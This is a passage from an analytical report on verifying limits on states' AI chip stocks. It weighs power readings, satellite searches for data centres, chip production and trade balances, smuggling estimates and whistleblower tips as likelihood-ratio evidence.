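Readings that do not match are often ambiguous. With s = 5 MW, a reading of 90 MW raises the odds of a 10,000-chip diversion from that site, relative to compliance, about sevenfold. A reading of 95 MW, halfway between the two expected loads, leaves those odds unchanged. A compliant site would read 95 MW or less about one time in six, so with ten sites inspectors should expect one or two such readings even if the state is honest.

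If the state takes 1,000 chips from each of the ten sites, each matching reading has a ratio of 0.98, and the ten together have a ratio of 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. Adding up the ten meters gives the same answer, because the missing power totals 10 MW but the combined error grows to about 16 MW. A clean random sample of 299 chips would still have a ratio of 0.05.

Even a combined ratio of 0.82 overstates the evidence if the ten readings share a source of error. If inspectors have misjudged how much power this model of chip draws, they have misjudged it at every site, and the readings are not conditionally independent. If all of the error is shared, the other nine readings add nothing to the first, and the combined ratio stays at 0.98. Similarly, averaging a year of hourly readings removes hour-to-hour variation but not the error in converting power to chip numbers, so the readings don't count as thousands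 of separate pieces of evidence.

The formula also applies to extra chips. If a state hides undeclared chips at a declared site, the power reading will be too high instead of too low. A reading that matches the declaration is exactly as strong evidence against 10,000 extra chips as against 10,000 missing ones.

### Counting cooling units from above

Governments without access to a site's meters can estimate its power from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much power the building can handle. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

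IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead, and

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the server overhead accounts for the other parts of a server. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

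The method is usually less precise than that. The model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had used those same comparisons to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications suggest that its estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

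A cooling estimate that falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases has a standard error of about 26%. If a state declared 100,000 chips at a site but had installed 110,000, an estimate that matched the declaration would be about 0.94 times as likely as if the declaration were true. This likelihood ratio would fall to 0.14 only if the site had roughly 70% more chips than declared. Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from sources that include direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

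Even precise cooling estimates are of little use for detecting diversion, because the cooling units stay on the roof when someone removes the chips. A count of the units is the same before and after, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Signs of activity are more useful. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that one building was operating from the coloured traces its spinning fans left in a satellite image. Thermal cameras can also show heat. However, neither sign would reveal that someone had removed a tenth of the chips.

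### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellite images may be more useful for finding a hidden stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found that facilities get much harder to find as they get smaller, because their cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary users of similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, bitcoin mines |
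| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | Many mid-size commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents to use the same chillers as hospitals, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

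The evidence that satellites can find the larger facilities comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his test sample, it found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten report these results but do not say how many large sites the classifier found. At the 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% if it found ten out of ten, or 90% if it found thirty out of thirty. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail.

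They don't give a false-alarm rate either, which matters as much as the hit rate when searching a whole country. For example, a classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand suspects for every million buildings it examined, and someone would have to rule out each one.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They write that it shows sites of that size can be detected but doesn't set a lower limit, because more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might find smaller ones. The figure is also based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the building. They conclude that if a state is actively concealing its facilities, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

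Some data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even when their owners aren't trying to conceal anything. Amazon's standard building is one example, and according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Besides cooling, it looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it remain visible.

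### Ordinary buildings that look alike

Satellite images can show that a building is large and well cooled, but Scher and Thiergart think the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They suggest thermal images as a further clue, because a data centre that runs day and night may stay within a narrow temperature range.

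Bitcoin mines are a problem for this approach because they also run banks of processors around the clock. SatVu (2025), a company specialising in thermal images from space, released an image to demonstrate its technology that shows a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, belonging to a bitcoin mining company. Working cooling systems and substations are visible in the image.

Electricity records also make it hard to tell AI data centres from other heavy users. Analysts can search a utility's data for large, almost constant loads, which rules out offices that empty at night. With a threshold of 10 MW, they would find several hundred to more than a thousand ordinary data centres worldwide, according to an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten that probably undercounts Chinese ones. With a threshold of 100 kW, they would find 10,000 to 30,000. The search would also find factories that run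 continuously and bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so that using both narrows the list of suspected sites more than using either alone. The assumption holds for a building that looks like a warehouse but uses a surprising amount of electricity. It mostly fails for a bitcoin mine or a chemical plant, because the same machinery draws the power and needs the cooling. Once analysts have seen the cooling towers, they learn little more from a large constant load. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as a site visit.

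### How much searchers have found so far

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public test of how much a search can find. By late November 2026 it covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 these sites held 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

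The 46% figure is not the probability that a search would find a secret site. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, most of them American and opened since 2024, so it has not looked for many of the missing ones. It also warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. On the other hand, the owners of the sites it did find were mostly not hiding them. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a database and then looks for the building. For example, after reading that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and identified the site by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. A state with a hidden stock of chips would try not to provide such leads.

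The value of a search that finds nothing therefore depends on how the state would store its chips. Suppose the state in the illustrative example is equally likely to keep its 10,000 hidden chips in one 10 MW building, which a search would find 80% of the time, or to spread them over a hundred containers that no search can tell from ordinary equipment. Suppose also that inspectors can visit and clear every innocent look-alike. If the hidden stock exists, the chance of finding nothing is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.6, which is also the likelihood ratio. On its own, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden stock from 5% to about 3%. If the stock exists after all, the chance that it is in containers has risen from 50% to 83%. Even a perfect search for large buildings could not bring the ratio below 0.5, because it would still miss the containers.

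## Production, export and sales records

Satellite searches may miss a hundred containers of chips, but a state must make or buy chips before it can hide them. Few companies can manufacture AI chips, and they record how many they produce and whom they sell to. Governments can add up these records, compare the total with a state's declaration, and look for chips that were made and delivered but not reported.

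### The chip balance

The calculation resembles the material balance used in nuclear accounting, except that it counts whole chips. It adds the chips a state has produced and imported since records began, then subtracts those it has exported, scrapped or declared, leaving the number that is unexplained. The table shows this *chip balance* for the example state with a million declared chips. All figures are illustrative, and the errors are standard deviations.

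| Line | Chips | Error | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced at home | +200,000 | 3,000 | Faulty chips discarded before sale |
| Imported | +900,000 | 15,000 | Mixed product codes, dates, smuggling |
| Exported | −60,000 | 8,000 | Resale, false export papers |
| Scrapped | −40,000 | 10,000 | Destruction that nobody witnessed |
| Declared | −1,000,000 | none | |
| Unexplained | 0 | 20,000 | |

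If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 20,000 chips. The declared line has no error because the number the state gave is known. Sampling separately checks whether those chips are still in their racks. A diverted chip stays on the list, so the balance is equally likely to close with or without diversion, which makes its likelihood ratio for diversion 1.

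The formula used for power readings also applies to a hidden stock. If the balance closes exactly, the likelihood ratio is exp(−d² / 2s²), where d is now the number of hidden chips and s is the error of the balance. With an error of 20,000 chips, the ratio is 0.88 for a hidden stock of 10,000 and 0.04 for one of 50,000. A closed balance is therefore strong evidence against a large hidden stock but very weak evidence against the 10,000 chips in the example, lowering the probability that they exist only from 5% to 4.4%.

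If sampling had already ruled out diversion, the balance's error would have to be about 5,400 chips, or roughly 0.5% of the declared stock, for the balance alone to bring the total probability of a violation down to 1%. Improving a single line achieves little. Halving the error on imports, the largest in the table, reduces the total error from 20,000 to about 15,000 chips and the ratio from 0.88 to 0.80.

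Records that leave some chips unaccounted for are often ambiguous too. If 30,000 chips were unaccounted for, the odds of a hidden stock of 10,000 chips would rise by a factor of only 1.9, and a compliant state's records would show a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

### Few factories, many resellers

The production line is the easiest to check because few firms are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Auditors can compare one firm's figures with another's. If the memory makers sold enough memory for a million AI chips but the packaging plants reported 900,000, auditors would need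 an explanation for the difference.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They argue that if every new chip were tracked from the factory to a monitored site, governments would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

An exact count of output does not show where the chips went. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, mentions that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. Most chips also change hands several times. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip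 may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling.

Errors can also arise without smuggling. A company that scraps old servers may sell some for parts, and a scrapping certificate is only the owner's word unless inspectors watch the destruction. Operators keep spare chips to replace those that fail. If the illustrative state kept one spare for every fifty installed chips and forgot to declare the spares, 20,000 chips would be unexplained. If the seller's books close one month before the buyer's, the two records for a state that imports 300,000 chips a year would differ by about 25,000 chips, which alone exceeds the error assumed in the table.

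Customs records also do not count AI chips separately. They list broad categories of goods, usually by value. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* found that Taiwan's records of computer parts sent to Malaysia might include AI chips, but the category also covers other components. Even when every item is an AI server, analysts must estimate the number of chips from the dollar value. In the smuggling cases for which Epoch AI lists a manufacturer's price, that price ranges from $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, or 20% either side of the midpoint. A 20% error on 900,000 imported chips is 180,000 chips. With an error that large, a closed balance would have a ratio of 0.96 even for a hidden stock of 50,000. The balance in the table is possible only if sellers report the number of chips.

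### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI's worldwide tally is the largest public attempt at such accounting. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI traced 78% of AI chips to an owner. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip companies' reported revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI assumes that every chip designed by Google or Amazon belongs to its designer and that every Huawei chip goes to Chinese customers. Chip companies book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be running until weeks or months later. The headline figures exclude unsold stock.

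These totals are also hard to turn into a balance for one country, because Epoch AI tracks who owns a chip, not where it is. An American cloud company's chips may be in Malaysia or Norway. Errors are correlated across owners. If Epoch AI has overestimated how many chips Nvidia sold, it has probably overestimated the holdings of every large Nvidia customer.

Further work might still leave about a million chips without a known owner. That would be a hundred times the hidden stock in the example, but it would be very weak evidence that any state has a hidden stock. Public records would leave about this many chips unaccounted for whether or not a state was cheating, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Koopmanschap and Barten use the figure as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster that could be hidden.

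The balance can be much more revealing for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000, more than a third of the imports, were unexplained and too many to be spares. Some could still have been in warehouses or in transit, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere between none and all of them went to China. A year later, Malaysia was investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had left the country, and the company had announced an audit of its inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

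If those chips did go to China, the gap appeared in the accounts of a firm in Southeast Asia, and China's own records could have looked correct. A balance for one suspect state can therefore miss smuggled chips that a balance covering its trading partners would reveal.

### Two countries' records of the same trade

A shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' customs records, and a smuggler may have falsified only one of them. Juniewicz, of Epoch AI, compared these records for computer servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz concluded that the pattern was consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, the $3.2 billion difference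 would buy roughly 85,000 to 128,000 chips.

Smuggling would explain why the Chinese figure is larger. Epoch AI points out that selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to mislabel them. An exporter in Malaysia has more reason, especially since July 2025. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced US chips that month. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case in which someone had declared servers as electric components before sending them on to another Asian country. Such a shipment would be missing from Malaysia's server exports but could still appear in the other country's server imports.

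Differences between import and export records can also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a company assembles servers in Malaysia and sells them to China through a dealer in Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. One customs office may classify a machine as a server while the other classifies it as computer parts. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may never enter the export figures. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few percent and cannot explain a sixfold difference. And many servers contain no restricted chips.

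Saying that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling addresses only how likely such a gap would be if there were smuggling. The likelihood ratio divides that probability by the probability of seeing the gap without smuggling. For illustration, suppose that smuggling on this scale would produce a gap this large half the time. If honest trade would produce one 10% of the time, the ratio is 5. If sales through Singapore are so common that honest trade would produce one 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.25. Analysts could estimate the probability under honest trade by comparing Chinese and Malaysian records for goods that nobody has a reason to smuggle, such as ordinary laptops, or for servers in the years before the export controls.

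A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) used Taiwanese government data to report that Malaysia had imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes most AI chips, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The surge raised suspicions that chips were going on to China. But buyers also had a lawful reason to hurry, since a new US export rule was due to take effect on 15 May, as Tom's Hardware noted. Grant-Chapman (2026), in *Transshipment Crackdowns Won’t Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance*, makes a similar objection about trade in the opposite direction. The White House alleges that Chinese goods reach the United States through third countries to avoid tariffs, and Grant-Chapman argues that this explanation overlooks real changes in where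 companies make things.

### Estimating smuggling from both ends

In April 2026 Epoch AI combined several kinds of evidence to estimate how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The estimate relies on the fact that a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the total from each end separately. (It calls the first step "diversion", although here the chips leave a commercial supply chain and not a declared stock.)

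Epoch AI's supply-side estimate starts with smuggling cases alleged in indictments and press investigations. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be false or overstated, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected smuggling.

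A rough version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, shows how much each adjustment matters.

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Super Micro shipments reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints and adding the smaller cases reduces 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 191,000.
2. It assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which leaves about 153,000.
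3. It assumes that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from the third step. Dividing 153,000 by a detection rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, and dividing it by 80% gives 190,000, which almost reproduces the interval. The report's main text uses this 10–80% range, though a note gives 10–60%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The central value draws on studies of other crimes, which estimate detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

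The other estimate starts with sellers in China. Journalists found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States had banned sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and raises the total to account for the rest. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

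The closeness of the two results offers little reassurance because both intervals are so wide. If the errors are independent, the medians would have to differ by a factor of six or seven for the difference to be surprising.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every uncertain input thousands of times to show the spread of results. It averages the two sides' draws, weighting the supply side more heavily because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

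An alternative to averaging is to apply Bayes' rule, which treats each side as evidence about one unknown total and multiplies the two likelihoods. If both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and their errors are independent, this gives a median of about 600,000 and an interval of about 270,000 to 1.3 million. The difference from the averaged result is small compared with the uncertainty about detection. Both methods narrow the interval because the two sides' errors partly cancel, but the errors would cancel less if both sides relied on the same press reports.

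### Chips, H100-equivalents and dollars

Published figures for chip smuggling differ partly because they use different units. In Epoch AI's conversions, one A100, an older Nvidia chip, counts as about a third of an H100, and one B200, a newer model, as about two and a half. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips could therefore equal about 3,000 to 25,000 H100s, depending on the model. A chip balance therefore needs a separate account for each model.

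| Source | Period | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 (median) |
| Tavenner | 2024–25 | Chips | More than 450,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | Chips | 466,000 (median) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 (median) |

Tavenner, writing for CSET, quotes the figure of more than 450,000 from an unnamed estimate. This closely matches Epoch AI's count of chips, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 and should not be treated as a second, independent finding. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk was nearly the same number, 452,000, but measured in H100-equivalents rather than chips.

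C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could find in documents. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

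The two results are compatible, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. But they show that such a search proves little when it finds nothing. If documents name only one smuggled chip in a thousand, a state could hide thousands of chips without any appearing in them.

Besides smuggling chips, companies can get computing power by renting chips in other countries and using them remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A chip in Malaysia counts in Malaysia's balance even if a company in China rents it. An agreement that limited only the chips on a state's own territory would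 therefore not limit its remote use of chips abroad.

### When a state controls the records

Most of this evidence concerns firms that break another country's export rules, and much of it would be weaker against a government that was itself hiding chips. The Malaysian gap was visible because China published import figures that nobody had altered to match Malaysia's. A government hiding chips could alter its own import figures to match its partner's. If it sees those figures before publishing its own, a match is almost no evidence that its records are accurate.

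Epoch AI's method would work less well on a state programme. Its estimate of how much smuggling is detected draws on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where governments investigate private offenders, but a state is unlikely to expose its own programme. Most of the market evidence would also disappear. Chinese dealers could be counted because they advertise to customers, but a military laboratory supplied directly by a state-owned factory needs no dealer.

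Records outside the state's control would remain more useful if the state falsified its own. If the hidden chips came from TSMC, then TSMC, the server maker and the exporting country would all have records of them, which the state could not erase by falsifying its customs data. If the chips came from a domestic factory, there may be no foreign record of them. This is a practical possibility, since CNAS lists Huawei chips made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC among China's sources of computing power. For such chips, foreign suppliers' sales of memory and factory equipment could give only an indirect limit on output.

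Suppose there is an even chance that a hidden stock came through records the state can falsify, in which case the balance would close as well as it would for an honest state. A closed balance with an error of 20,000 chips would then have a ratio of 0.52 for a hidden stock of 50,000, instead of 0.04, and 0.94 for one of 10,000. More accurate foreign records could never bring either ratio below 0.5. Only access to the state's own factories could do that, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

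Better records are easier to arrange for chips that have not been made yet. CNAS proposes that US authorities require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. If parties to an agreement adopted a similar rule and listed each chip by serial number, they could match individual chips instead of estimating totals from dollar values, which would remove most of the errors from dates and product codes. Chips sold before the rule began would still have incomplete histories, so a state that wanted a hidden stock would do best to set aside some of those chips before signing the agreement.

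## Intelligence reports and whistleblowers

A state can keep chips out of its records by setting them aside before it signs an agreement, but it needs people to choose the chips, alter the paperwork, move the hardware and connect it to power. Any of them might talk to a journalist, an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors among the ways to gain confidence that a state has no secret data centres. They think governments could put these methods in place in less than a year.

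### What a tip or a silent year is worth

Suppose a hidden stock of chips has a 60% chance of producing a credible tip within a year, and false tips appear in 10% of the years in which a state complies. Both figures are illustrative. A tip then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. A year without a tip is evidence of compliance, with a ratio of 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44.

In the example, if sampling has ruled out diversion, the probability of a hidden stock is 5.3%, or odds of 1 to 18. A tip raises the probability to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so compliance is still three times as probable as a violation. A year without a tip lowers the probability from 5.3% to 2.4%.

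The chance of a tip depends on how many people know the secret. If n people know and each has a chance p of talking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody talks is (1 − p)ⁿ. False tips are assumed to be equally likely whether or not the state is cheating. They therefore cancel out, and (1 − p)ⁿ is also the likelihood ratio of a silent year. This is the formula for a clean sample, with people in place of chips. With 300 people and p = 0.27%, the ratio is 0.44, as above. With 30 people and the same p, it is 0.92, and the likelihood ratio of a tip falls from 6 to 1.7.

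The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Human sources are much more useful for detecting secret production than secret storage, because production involves far more people. South Africa's secret weapons programme reportedly employed 1,000 people in total, but never more than 300 at once. Storage needs few staff, and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. Similarly, a few guards could look after chips in a locked warehouse, but a state would also need technicians and researchers to train AI systems on them.

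A second silent year is weaker evidence than the first, because a small and loyal group that kept quiet last year will probably keep quiet this year. Multiplying the ratios of successive silent years, which would give 0.20 after two years and 0.09 after three, therefore overstates the evidence against a hidden stock. Suppose that two thirds of hidden stocks would produce a tip in 85% of years, while the rest never leak and produce only the usual false tips. The average chance of a tip in the first year is still 60%. The ratio is then 0.35 after two silent years and 0.34 after three, and it can never fall below one third. In the example, the probability of a hidden stock would stop falling at about 1.8%, above the 1% target.

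Governments can try to make people more likely to report violations. The National Academies suggest that treaty members pass laws requiring their citizens to report violations to an international commission and giving them immunity when they do. This idea is known as societal verification. Inspectors could also ask for confidential interviews with the people most likely to know about violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds anonymous reporting channels, lie detection for officials who would know about a secret project, and sting operations against chip owners willing to supply such a project.

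Cash rewards could have mixed effects because they would also attract made-up tips. In the example, the chance that someone who knows about the stock reports it within a year is about 56%, and false tips account for the rest of the 60% chance of a tip. If a reward raised the chance of a true report to 80% but tripled the rate of false tips to 30%, a year without tips would become stronger evidence against the stock's existence, with a ratio of 0.2 instead of 0.44, but a tip would become weaker evidence for it, with a ratio of 2.9 instead of 6.

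### Grading sources and the CIA's trials

Intelligence agencies do not usually express the value of a report as a likelihood ratio. NATO members grade each report with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability cannot be judged. The number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged. In an example from *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), an officer receives a message about submarines from a source graded D, which means that she is not usually reliable and there is significant doubt about her honesty, although she has provided valid information before. A rule attached to grade D converts the officer's initial view of the message's credibility into a revised one.

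In these grades, a 1 means that other sources agree, so an analyst who also multiplies in those sources counts them twice. The grades also do not show how much more probable a report would be if there were a violation than if there were not. A reliable source might truthfully report that a ministry has bought a warehouse, but that is very weak evidence of hidden chips.

In 1967 the CIA tested whether Bayes' rule could help. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, describes how the agency replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Analysts did not have to judge whether missiles were coming. They judged only the likelihood ratio, L, of each piece of evidence and the probability, r, that the report was accurate. The formula was

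revised odds = prior odds × Lʳ.

If the reliability r is 1, the report counts in full, and if r is 0, it leaves the odds unchanged. For example, Cuban officials had hinted that their country would be much stronger by September. The analysts gave these hints a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, which multiplied the odds by 1.22. They gave signs of friction between Cuba and Moscow a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which multiplied the odds by 0.86, so the two items almost cancelled out.

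The exponent is meant for a ratio that the analyst estimated by assuming the report is true. The ratio of 6 for a tip about hidden chips already allows for false tips, so applying the exponent to it would discount the tip twice.

The analysts started with odds of 1 to 10 for January 1962 that the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles. The odds rose to 1 to 3 by mid-September, which supported the official estimate published that month, and were even by the end of the first week of October. An American spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October. The trial seems encouraging, but the analysts chose the ratios in 1967, when they already knew that the missiles had been shipped. The result also depended heavily on the starting odds, because the evidence covered few separate subjects. If the analysts had started at 1 to 100, the same evidence would have raised the odds to only 1 to 10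 in October.

Refugee reports were particularly difficult to assess. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles would rate such reports as unreliable, then treat their unreliability as support for that view. Zlotnick instead set aside whether a report was true and asked how much more often unconfirmed reports like it would appear if missiles were on their way than if they were not. The figures of 60% and 10% for tips about hidden chips are based on the same approach.

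The CIA trial also counted several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence. Otherwise, heavily reported events would have outweighed more important ones that few people had noticed.

Bayes' rule did help with one common error. Psychologists at the University of Michigan gave volunteers a series of events and asked how much more likely each would be before a war than in peacetime. When the volunteers' answers implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically estimated the overall odds at only 2 to 1. Zlotnick (1972) noted in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that people seem to be better at judging single items of evidence than at combining them. But he thought that judging the items was often harder, and no formula can do that. The CIA's results also varied by subject. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of three of the agency's studies, describes the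 one on the Middle East as less satisfying than the other two.

### Four ways to estimate the chance of detection

A number like 60% has to come from somewhere. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, propose four ways to find such numbers for secret nuclear plants. Inspectors can already calculate their chance of detecting a violation at a declared site. Without a comparable figure for undeclared sites, they cannot justify how they divide their budget between the two. (The paper feeds the figures into a game between a state and its inspectors.)

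The simplest method estimates the probability of detecting undeclared nuclear sites by analogy with declared ones. Inspectors who apply every available measure at a declared site can reach a detection probability of 90%, so the method assumes the same figure for undeclared sites if inspectors use every measure there, and 45% if they use only half. These figures are almost impossible to check. There is also little reason to expect the two probabilities to match, since inspectors know where a declared site is, while a secret one could be anywhere in the country.

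In a Bayesian method, analysts list signs of a secret plant, such as purchases of special equipment, and estimate how probable each sign is with and without a plant. They then calculate the probability of a plant for every combination of signs and raise an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. The detection probability is the share of real plants for which they would raise an alarm. Listner and colleagues have no good way to choose the prior, which is the probability of a plant before any signs are considered. They note that treating states equally would mean giving them all the same prior, which hardly reflects reality.

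The choice of prior can determine whether inspectors ever raise an alarm. Suppose that inspectors of the illustrative state raise one when the probability of a hidden stock exceeds 20%. With a prior of 5.3%, a tip raises the probability to 25%, so they detect a hidden stock 60% of the time. With a prior of 2%, the same tip raises the probability only to 11%, so they never raise an alarm.

Historical records offer a more direct estimate. Analysts divide the number of violations that inspectors missed by the total number of past violations. This is easy to do, but there have been few violations to count. Analysts also can't count violations that never came to light, so the estimate understates how often inspectors miss them.

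The last method divides intelligence work into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on the results. If a failure at any stage is enough to miss a violation, and the failures are independent, the chance of missing it is

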